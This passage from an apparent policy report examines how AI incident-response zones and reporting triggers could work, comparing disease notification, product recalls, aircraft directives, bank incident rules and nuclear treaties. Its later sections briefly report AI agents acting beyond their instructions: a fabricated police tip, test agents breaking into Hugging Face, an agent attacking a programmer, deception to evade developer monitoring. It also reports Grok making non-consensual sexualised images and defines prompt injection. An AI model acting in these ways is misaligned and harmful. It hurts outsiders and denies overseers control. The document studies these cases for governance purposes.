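The company's changes to its product seem to have done more to stop the images. Conger and colleagues found that the paywall reduced their number significantly. After the second round of restrictions, Grok's public account mostly did not respond to requests for bikini images, though it still produced images with leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither change covered Grok's separate app and website.

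The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a test of the chatbot by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, typically saying that the subject had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The article does not separate the results by country, and nobody asked for full nudity, so the test can't show how well any geoblock worked. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the same or nearly the same requests, so a developer evidently can make its product refuse them without first working out where anyone is.

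Blocking may have been more useful as leverage. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026) describes all three bans as conditional: access would return once X and xAI obeyed local law and added stronger safeguards. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by January 26, after X agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia obtained written guarantees before restoring access, Carmona (2026) reported in early February in *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*. The bans' contribution is hard to judge because California, Britain and the European Commission were pressing the company in the same weeks.

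Trajano also warned that national bans could push harmful material into less regulated places. The closure of the deepfake pornography site Mr. Deepfakes in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a law against such images, provides some evidence for this. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) estimated the deepfake activity to expect on three other sites from activity in their ordinary pornographic sections. Actual deepfake activity rose above the estimate and stayed there. On one site the rise began before both the vote and the closure, which makes the cause less certain, and the study did not measure the whole internet. But it found no sustained fall on any of the three sites and no evidence that they were taking material down.

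In March 2026 a Dutch court issued a ban that applies according to where the person in the picture lives. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the order forbids X and xAI from letting Grok undress residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent. X also may not offer Grok on its platform while the chatbot can still do this. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to a cap of €10 million after 100 days. Offlimits, the Dutch online-abuse centre that brought the case, had used screenshots to show that Grok could still make such images after new safeguards were introduced.

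Defining the boundary by where victims live is an improvement, but Grok cannot determine where the person in a photograph lives. Offlimits (2026) therefore argues that the company must withdraw the function worldwide. DutchNews.nl (2026) reads the ban more narrowly, as covering only images that show residents of the Netherlands and have spread there. If Offlimits is right, a boundary based on one country's residents becomes worldwide in practice.

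### What place still decides

The Amsterdam District Court could direct its order at specific companies. Its *Interim Judgement* (2026) lists three defendants, based in Palo Alto, Bastrop (Texas) and Dublin. According to Golunova, the court found that it had jurisdiction over xAI, a Californian company, because xAI controls the processing of personal data about people who live in the Netherlands.

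Police also need a physical address to carry out a search. French officers searched X's offices in February, according to news.at's *US-Gericht stoppt KI-Nacktbild-Verbot nach Klage von Musks*. The article also describes a Minnesota law that forbids websites and software developers from letting users make realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photographs. A US appeals court suspended the law after xAI challenged it, so for now the ban cannot be enforced in Minneapolis against a function that breaches a court order in Amsterdam.

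A regulator with power over a company can still be slow to use it. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its investigation of X in January 2026 and by mid-October had not decided whether the company had broken the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think so, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before it decides. In the meantime xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has stopped users in Britain from viewing, making or sharing pornography on the separate Grok service, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. That block also depends on the user's location, so it doesn't stop a user in Ohio from making pornography from a photograph of somebody in Leeds.

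Computers also have physical locations. A thief who needs 13 powerful chips will probably rent them from a data centre, and a court can order the data centre's owner to switch them off. But somebody running a small model on a laptop is much harder to find.

Physical harm also has a location, as in the Central City water exercise. Officials planning for bottled water, ambulances or evacuation can keep using distance and geography.

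### Whether to keep the nuclear comparison

If the radius doesn't carry over, the whole comparison with nuclear technology might seem mistaken. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and it reports several objections to the comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a nuclear weapon. Private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and progress is fast. People also don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

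Several of the works Hatz reviews propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues, who wrote one of those works, accept that the parallel has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. The second limit matters more for emergency planning, because weights can be copied. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running a copy can take a dozen or so, so controlling chips is much less effective once others have the weights.

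Hatz still defends the comparison because she thinks it can be useful without supplying a template. It gives people concepts to use in debate, helps them see which approaches are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The closest work to emergency planning is a newer group of papers on domestic safety regulation, which she finds fairly optimistic. Some of these borrow the principle that a developer must show in advance that its risks stay below a set level. Others borrow the practice of reporting and investigating accidents and near misses, meaning events that did no serious harm but exposed a failure that could have.

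The defence seems right for emergency planning. Nuclear planners choose a range of accidents, work out who would be exposed, decide beforehand what level of danger justifies which action, and tie permission to operate to the result. None of those steps requires measuring distance. But nuclear plans also assume one operator, one regulator and a fenced site, and an official who copies the steps without noticing those assumptions may produce a plan that covers only the developer's headquarters.

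### What could replace distance

Distance separates people who need protection now from people who can wait, and whatever replaces it must do the same. For misuse through an API, the obvious replacement is access, meaning who can use the dangerous capability and how easily. The provider can reduce the number of people with access in minutes by closing accounts or asking for identification, and X's paywall was a crude version of this. However, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that a narrow group increasingly decides who may use the most capable models, on national security grounds and on terms that outsiders can't see.

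When model weights are stolen or leaked, the number of copies indicates whether containment is still possible. Police can try to recover three known copies, but after 30,000 downloads it is better to focus on protecting likely targets. Responders will rarely have an exact count, and the number of separate holders matters more than the number of files, since one person may keep ten backups.

Connection is a better measure than distance when an AI agent is running uncontrolled on other people's systems. A hospital in Osaka that shares passwords with a compromised supplier in Lyon is more exposed to the incident than the bakery next door to the supplier. Matias and Zhang make a related argument about regulation. They write that rules based on the computing power used for training can't account for agents, and that a system's autonomy, its setting and the tools it can use would be better guides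 to risk.

Responders also need to know who depends on the model, because switching it off can hurt people. Suppose 40 clinics use a model to sort urgent referrals. Halting it on a Monday morning could delay treatment for patients the original fault would not have affected. Similarly, the evacuation of Futaba Hospital endangered its patients.

The last candidate to replace distance is the time left to act, which dam planners already use when they draw zones by minutes of warning. It might be 13 minutes for a file in transit or several weeks for a bad chatbot update. Responders who have several weeks can trace connections and find out which clinics rely on the model, but in 13 minutes they can do neither, so somebody must already have the authority to cut the connection.

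## How other fields set boundaries without using distance

A circle on a map can't capture how disease, faulty products and computer failures spread, so the people who deal with them decide who is affected in other ways. Health officials trace exposure, product regulators identify the affected batch, and aviation regulators identify the affected design. Financial supervisors in the European Union (EU) count affected customers. Even nuclear planners rely on distance only at home, and a treaty sets a different test for warning other countries.

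### Tracing exposure to a disease

On May 2, 2026, the United Kingdom told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a cluster of severe respiratory illness, later identified as hantavirus, on a Dutch-flagged cruise ship in the Atlantic. The passengers came from 23 countries. Some had already left the ship at Saint Helena, so WHO alerted the 12 countries they came from. According to WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026), that alert led directly to the discovery of a case in Zurich on May 6, which a response zone drawn around the ship would have missed. The other passengers later went home from Tenerife for 42 days of monitoring.

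The International Health Regulations, which bind 197 states, govern this response. An older version covered only a few named diseases. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments rewrote it to cover any event that might spread disease across borders.

Britain's protocol for applying the rules, *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), lists four diseases for which a country must always report even one confirmed case to WHO: smallpox, polio, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Officials must apply a four-question test to a second group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague and Ebola. They use the same test for any other event that could matter internationally, even if they don't know its cause.

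1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. National officials should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours.

Requiring only two answers lets officials act on partial knowledge. If somebody stole a model's weights, officials could probably say on the first day that the event was unusual and might spread internationally, before they knew whether it had hurt anyone. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) adapts the always-notify list to AI incidents such as stolen weights.

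The 24-hour deadline runs from the assessment, so a country can meet it and still warn other countries far too late. In 2026, Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for weeks before anyone identified it. The first patient known at the time, a health worker, fell ill on April 24. On May 5, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days, and laboratory tests confirmed Ebola on May 15. By then, there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths (WHO, 2026).

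Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reports that genetic sequencing later put the start of the outbreak even earlier, in February, and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths by December 2.

Part of the delay came from a test that could recognise only one strain of Ebola. Bonnerot, Kasongo and colleagues (2026) report in *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected, sources say* that the laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, could test for the Zaire strain, which had caused most of Congo's earlier outbreaks, but not for the Bundibugyo strain behind this outbreak. When the samples came back negative, the laboratory set them aside instead of sending them to Kinshasa for further work.

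The four-question test arguably didn't require a diagnosis. An unexplained illness that kills four health workers in four days is serious and unusual, so two of the four answers are yes. An AI developer that searches its logs only for familiar kinds of misuse could make the same mistake as the laboratory.

Detection also tends to be slower than notification in less dramatic outbreaks. A widely used target gives officials seven days to detect an outbreak, one more to notify health authorities, and another seven to complete the early response. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers 134 events in Liberia between January 2024 and June 2025. Officials met the notification target in 131 of them but the detection target in only 97. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* found a similar pattern across WHO's African Region, where notification usually took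 no more than a day. Detection took 18 days for Marburg virus, a delay that a shorter reporting deadline would have done little to reduce.

Governments are sometimes slow to confirm outbreaks that others already suspect. On January 10, 2025, sources inside Tanzania told WHO about suspected Marburg cases, and WHO alerted other countries three days later (WHO, 2025). Tanzania's health minister replied that every sample had tested negative. The president confirmed an outbreak the following week, according to The Star's *Tanzania finally confirms outbreak of Marburg virus disease* (2025). The first patient had probably fallen ill on December 9, six weeks before that confirmation. WHO eventually counted 10 cases, all fatal (WHO, 2025).

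WHO could act before Tanzania confirmed anything because the regulations let it use unofficial reports. WHO can ask a government to verify a report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO says its staff screened 224,000 pieces of information in 2025, including news articles, and identified 116 major events. No comparable body can ask a government to verify an unofficial report of an AI incident.

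Amendments agreed in 2024, and in force for most countries since September 2025, strengthened this arrangement. They changed "may" to "should" in several places, as the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows. If a country turns down WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should now share what it knows with other countries. A country that has too little information to complete the four-question test should still keep WHO informed.

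The amendments also added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". WHO declared the Ebola outbreak an international emergency in May 2026, but its expert committee agreed that the outbreak did not reach the new level, according to CBS News' *WHO says Ebola not a "pandemic emergency"*. Governments had turned down a proposed lower level, the "early action alert", for events short of an international emergency. Eleven countries, including the United States, have rejected the 2024 amendments altogether.

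WHO can recommend a response but can't compel one. Within days of the Ebola declaration, the United States imposed a nationality-based entry ban on travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended for 90 days the immigration documents of residents of the same countries. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) criticises such measures for being based on nationality instead of infection risk. It also warns that they discourage countries from reporting the next outbreak. The national blocks on Grok had a similar weakness because they were based on the user's location.

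Exposure tracing works partly because infections run their course. A ship's passenger who stays healthy for 42 days can come off the list. By contrast, someone with a copy of a model can keep it for years and pass it on in an afternoon, with no outward sign that they have it. The regulations also make each country responsible for events in its own territory. This works when a patient is in a hospital in Bunia, but less well when someone copies a model in Dublin and runs it in São Paulo.

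### Recalling a batch

In February 2022 the American manufacturer Abbott recalled powdered infant formula made at its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports of bacterial infections in babies. Parents could check the code and expiry date on a can to see whether the recall covered it. It did if the code began with a number from 22 to 37 and included K8, SH or Z2, and the expiry date was April 1, 2022 or later. The recall applied wherever the can was, and the can next to it on the shelf might be safe.

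The company also has to decide how far down the distribution chain the recall should go. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, a recall can stop at wholesalers, continue to shops, or reach consumers. The choice depends on how dangerous the product is and how widely the company has distributed it. A recall of formula that might carry dangerous bacteria has to reach consumers, whereas a recall for a minor labelling error might stop at wholesalers.

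The company then checks whether its customers received the notice and acted on it. The FDA's rules describe five levels of these "effectiveness checks". The company contacts every customer that received the product at the highest level, more than 10% of them at the second, 10% at the third, 2% at the fourth and none at the lowest.

Recalls become much larger when the faulty product is an ingredient. In January 2009 the Peanut Corporation of America began recalling peanut butter and peanut paste during a salmonella outbreak that infected more than 700 people and that investigators linked to nine deaths. Other manufacturers had put the company's peanuts into biscuits, ice cream and pet food, and the recalls eventually covered more than 3,900 products. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's AI model is in much the same position as those biscuit makers. If the underlying model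 is faulty, the company needs to know which version it bought and to tell its own customers about the fault.

The recall method suits a model that stays on its provider's computers. The version number serves as a batch code, and the provider has a list of accounts and can withdraw the version in minutes. It could then check for requests that still reach the old version. But withdrawal can hurt customers, such as the 40 clinics that relied on a model to sort referrals. Similarly, when Abbott stopped production at Sturgis, the closure contributed to a national shortage of infant formula.

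If someone steals a model's weights and shares copies, customer lists can't be used to trace the copies past the thief. Recovering the weights is also harder to confirm, because a person who hands over a drive may have kept a copy of its contents, whereas a shop that sends back a can of formula no longer has it.

### Grounding a design

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to inspect, repair, change or stop flying aircraft of a particular design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same type. The directive lists the models it covers and sometimes the serial numbers. An aircraft on the American register has to comply wherever it is in the world.

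A directive doesn't automatically bind aircraft registered in other countries. The country responsible for a design sends safety information to the countries where the aircraft is registered, and each of them decides what to require. They often adopt the original directive, but they can act sooner. In 2019, several countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did.

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual, and the 737 MAX kept flying. An FAA analysis in December estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX,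 flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12. The FAA, which had approved the design, waited until March 13. At the time, 59 airlines had 387 of the aircraft in service. European regulators used an airworthiness directive for their own airlines and a separate order for foreign ones, while the FAA used an emergency order. In November 2020 the FAA let the aircraft return to service under a new directive that required revised software and other changes. European regulators kept it grounded until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023.

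Regulators never had trouble identifying the affected aircraft. In November 2018 the FAA sent its directive to the right airlines about the right model, but the directive required too little. A well-drawn response zone can also fail if the action required inside it is too weak.

Copies of an AI model are more alike than aircraft from one production line, so a flaw in the weights will be in every exact copy. But an aircraft has a registration number and a known owner, and it needs an airport, while a person can run copied weights without any of these. A model is also much easier to alter than an airliner. A few hours of further training can produce a variant, and regulators would have to decide whether an order about the original covered it. An order that named only the model would also leave out the tools it can use.

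### Counting a bank's customers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. It has applied since January 2025. Gomez and colleagues contrast its thresholds, which a firm can measure, with vaguer definitions in AI law. The main ones are:

- more than 10% of the clients who use the affected service, or more than 100,000 clients
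- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU member states
- a cost of more than €100,000

Other thresholds include two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function. A firm has to report an incident if it affects a critical service and, generally, meets two thresholds. However, if a successful break-in affects such a service and could lead to a loss of data, the firm has to report it even if it doesn't meet a second threshold.

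The two client thresholds suit firms of different sizes. A savings bank with 30,000 customers reaches the first when an incident affects 3,001 of them. A bank with 20 million customers reaches the second when an incident affects 100,001, or only about 0.5% of them.

DORA also makes firms add up smaller incidents. If incidents with the same apparent root cause happen at least twice in six months and would together count as major, the firm must report them as one. Suppose a bank's payment service fails for 90 minutes in February, April and June, each time because of the same expired security certificate. Each failure affects 40,000 different customers out of 2 million, all in one country, and costs €40,000. None is reportable alone. Together they affect 120,000 customers and cost €120,000, so they meet two thresholds.

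However, the bank adds up only its own incidents. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. DORA did not apply until six months later. Under the current rules, each European bank would have counted only its own customers and hours of disruption. A bank that recovered quickly might have had nothing to report, even though its computers had failed for the same reason as the others. Supervisors would have had to identify the shared cause from the reports they did receive.

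In the earlier invented example, a chatbot update harmed 3,000 of 300 million users. That is 0.001% of users and far below the 100,000 in these thresholds. The update would still qualify if the chatbot counted as a critical service, because it lasted more than a day and affected people in several countries. But almost any lasting fault in a chatbot used worldwide would also qualify, so duration and geographical spread would do little to separate serious incidents from minor ones here, although they help to do so at a bank.

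Counting the developer's customers is even less useful when model weights are stolen, because the developer's service may keep working normally while somebody uses a copy against people who were never customers.

### Warning other governments

On April 28, 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September, and it came into force in October.

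The duty to notify applies when an accident involves a country's nuclear facilities or activities, releases radioactive material or is likely to, and the release has crossed or could cross a border in a way that could affect another country's radiological safety. The duty can therefore begin before any contamination leaves the country.

The government must then notify the countries that the accident may physically affect. It can do this directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it must do it "forthwith" and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also share what it knows about the cause, the likely course of events, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective measures.

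The convention leaves much to the judgement of the government that has had the accident. It sets no dose or quantity that counts as significant for another country, and no deadline in hours. Reporting is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope found in spent nuclear fuel. France's radiation safety institute estimated that 100 to 300 terabecquerels had escaped, probably between the Volga and the Urals. It judged that a release of that size in France would have required protective measures within a few kilometres of the site. The IAEA asked countries for measurements and possible causes, and none reported an accident. Russia's weather service had recorded high levels in the southern Urals, but the state nuclear company denied that its plants were responsible.

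It is unclear whether anyone breached the convention. The concentrations elsewhere in Europe were far too low to harm people, so a government that knew about the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

Other countries knew that something had happened because their instruments could detect ruthenium thousands of kilometres from its source. No instrument can detect a stolen model crossing a border, so a government that kept quiet about such a theft might never be asked about it. The government might not know either, since a private developer could discover the theft weeks before telling any official. The duty to warn countries that may be "physically affected" also does little to identify whom to warn when the thief could use the model anywhere.

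### One theft under five sets of rules

In the hypothetical Dublin theft described earlier, one copy of the model ended up in a São Paulo data centre and another on a file-sharing network. Each precedent would put different people or systems inside the boundary.

| Precedent | Inside the line | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | Known holders of a copy and anyone they gave it to | Holders nobody can identify |
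| Product recall | Everyone on the distribution list for that version | The thief and his buyers |
| Airworthiness directive | Every registered system that runs the model, including the developer's own | Unregistered copies and, possibly, altered ones |
| DORA | The developer's systems and customers | People harmed by somebody else's copy |
| Early notification convention | Governments of countries the theft might affect | Companies and individuals, until a government warns them |

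The recall and the airworthiness directive would mainly burden lawful users. Their version of the model has no new defect, and shutting it down would not affect the copy in São Paulo. The developer would still have some reason to review its own service, because someone with the weights can study them for ways around the safeguards and then try those methods on the hosted model.

DORA's rule on break-ins could make the theft reportable straight away, although lawyers might argue over whether a contractor with a valid password had broken in. DORA's client thresholds would not help track the copies, because the number of affected customers could stay at zero however many people had the weights.

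Contact tracing, the method health officials use, is the most useful for the first few days. Investigators could start with one confirmed copy of the model and trace others from there. The police can ask the São Paulo data centre's customer where the file came from and who else has it. They would soon run out of people they could identify on the file-sharing network. The nuclear convention is more useful at that point, because governments can warn hospitals, banks and water companies without knowing who holds the model.

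## Deciding when an event counts as an incident

None of those five sets of rules would help until somebody decided that the Dublin theft was an incident. That might not be obvious in March, when the developer knows that a contractor has copied its weights but nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone. The developer needs a *trigger*, meaning a condition that starts an emergency response or creates a duty to report. That condition can be either harm or the theft itself.

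Waiting for harm before declaring an incident produces fewer false alarms, since a death or a failed payment system is hard to dispute, but the alarm may come too late. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI closed a user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia.

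Acting on the event itself would catch more of these cases early, but also many that would never have led to harm. Most people who type violent things into a chatbot never attack anyone, and police who received every such conversation would soon stop reading them.

A rough way to weigh the two errors is to respond when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the event will lead to serious harm, L is the harm that responding now would avoid, and C is the cost of responding. Suppose a response costs €200,000 and would avoid €50 million of damage if the threat is real. It is then worth responding to anything with more than a 0.4% chance of being real. If a day's delay cuts the avoidable damage to €1 million, the same response needs a 20% chance to be worthwhile.

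Stolen weights are therefore a strong case for acting early, because a response can achieve the most in the first hours. By contrast, a provider can still withdraw a bad chatbot update a week later, although it can't undo the injuries in between. Gomez and colleagues advise rating an incident at first by the worst outcome the evidence allows, and lowering the rating later. They draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open has value in itself when damage may be irreversible and its extent is uncertain.

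### What the laws count

Most of the legal triggers wait for harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
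- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, uses the term "critical safety incident". In the text that Sidhu and colleagues quote, it covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
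- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

According to Gomez and colleagues, California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act uses California's definition.

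Only the deception clause allows a report before anyone is hurt. Accounts of the California law differ on which harms must follow a theft of weights. The wording in Sidhu and colleagues requires death or bodily injury, while Gomez and colleagues add property damage in one passage and omit it in another. On either reading, the Dublin theft would not be reportable in March under the clause on stolen weights. It would become reportable when somebody used a copy to cause such harm, perhaps in São Paulo, and the developer might never learn of the harm.

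The theft of a model's weights alone doesn't meet the AI Act's definition either, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists it among the serious cybersecurity breaches that developers should report.

### When the agent is the source

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published definitions under which an event can count as an incident before it causes harm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

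An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must define the task or ensure human oversight, but the operator need not have stated them explicitly. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

This covers events that a cybersecurity team might not recognise as incidents. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised movement of physical machinery and unauthorised contact with outsiders. A team might also miss a false tip to police, because sending one doesn't require breaking into anything. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip on July 18, 2026, and that it went undetected for 72 days.

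The agencies' list also includes exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced. This probably covers the Anthropic tests in which Claude had internet access by mistake.

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. That excludes *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. It also excludes the actions of a model that someone deliberately trained to misbehave on a secret cue. The agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. If an agent empties an account because of a planted email, the source is the attacker. The exclusion helps a developer that wants to measure how often its models exceed their instructions without outside interference.

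A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in a TechRadar article that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and the co-founder puts the real number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing the agent involved, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. The co-founder also criticises the guidance for excluding prompt injection, which matters to the thousands of companies that use agents built by others.

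The objection is partly overstated. A company whose agent obeys a planted instruction may still have had a cybersecurity incident and can report it as one. The guidance also tells developers to notify outsiders whose systems an agent has compromised, according to the National Law Review. But a victim who finds that passwords have been stolen can't tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions or obeyed an attacker, and its operator may need days to find out. A planner can avoid the problem by basing the decision to respond on what the agent did and leaving the cause to investigators.

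The definitions give different answers for the same event. The table leaves aside which companies and products each law covers.

| Event | EU AI Act | California and New York | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor copies weights and no harm has followed | No | No | No, because a person took them |
| OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face | Only if the harm was serious enough | Probably only under the deception clause | Yes |
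| A planted email makes an agent pay out €40,000 | Only if that counts as serious harm to property | No | No, because an attacker directed it |
| A chatbot update leads 3,000 patients to stop their medicine | Yes, if it seriously harmed anyone's health | Probably not | No, because no agent breached its limits |

No column has a clear yes for the theft, the incident for which early action matters most. NIST may fill some of the other gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering adding a part to its main incident-response guide that would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

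### Near misses

The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The alert that OpenAI's monitoring tool raised on June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, may have been a near miss.

Gomez and colleagues point out that neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires companies to report near misses as such. Under the American guidance, a company first makes any report the law requires and may then share near misses with NIST and the NSA. Companies have some reason not to share them. The National Law Review expects the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that companies must hand over in lawsuits, so a record labelled "near miss" could later help somebody sue. International aviation rules reduce this problem by keeping safety investigations separate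 from blame and liability.

A company also has to decide what is worth reporting. If an agent tries a forbidden network address 10,000 times and the firewall blocks every attempt, the firewall has worked, and 10,000 reports would be useless. If the agent gets through the firewall and stops only because the server it was trying to reach is down for maintenance, luck prevented the incident. Gomez and colleagues note that these cases differ, but their framework does not yet include a way to classify them. A sensible rule would be to log both and report cases in which luck or the last working safeguard prevented serious harm.

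### Eight questions in order

Gomez and colleagues combine both kinds of trigger in a flowchart for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Each event ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to act together, "alert" means that others need information or that the affected country needs help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed, though a national one may be. An assessor works through eight questions:

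1. Did an AI system help to cause the event? If not, discard it. If the evidence is weak, keep it and investigate.
2. Is the system in scope? If not, discard it.
3. Is there an immediate threat? Escalate at once if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Do the same if the developer cannot confirm that it can correct or stop its system, or if the weights of a model that could greatly help attackers have leaked and nobody has confirmed containment.
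4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent events? If so, assess them together.
5. Has any type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? If so, escalate. Some milder cases of spread lead to an alert.
7. Will permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
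8. Was this a near miss that could have been severe, and could it happen in other developers' systems or in other countries? If so, send an alert. If not, discard it.

The question about immediate threats works like the always-notify list for diseases, and the question about shared causes resembles DORA's rule for adding up a bank's smaller failures. The time limit for linking events depends on what they share. It is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, about 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and about 90 days when different models independently show the same behaviour, because that pattern takes longer to notice.

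An assessor who reads the first question literally might answer no for the Dublin theft, because a person copied the weights, and discard the case. The third question is plainly meant to cover it, so asking that question first would be safer.

The question about spread has the opposite weakness, because any confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation, however small. Read literally, the rule would require an international response if a shopping assistant cost one customer in Leeds and another in Lyon €20 each.

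### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the questions on ten documented incidents, then varied the facts to see when the answers changed. On the original facts, they escalated five, put two on alert and discarded three.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm to critical infrastructure |
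| Grok made sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Many small harms with shared causes, in at least 12 countries |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border harm that included deaths |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Linked incidents, severe when combined |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm that would be hard to remove from the models |
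| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert | A near miss that could happen on other platforms |
| An agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Limited harm, but a warning about similar agents |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
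| OpenAI did not alert police before the British Columbia shooting | Discard | No evidence that the AI contributed to the attack |

The exposed database shows why the near-miss question is useful. Researchers from the security company Wiz got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, including some for agents with permission to handle money. The platform secured it within hours. Little harm had occurred, so a trigger based on severity alone would not have covered a flaw that other platforms might share.

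The British Columbia case, a failure to pass on a warning, is less reassuring. The flowchart excluded it because the first question is only whether AI helped to cause the event. A developer could therefore repeatedly fail to report dangerous users without meeting any of the triggers. Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of treating such failures as hazards under the near-miss question.

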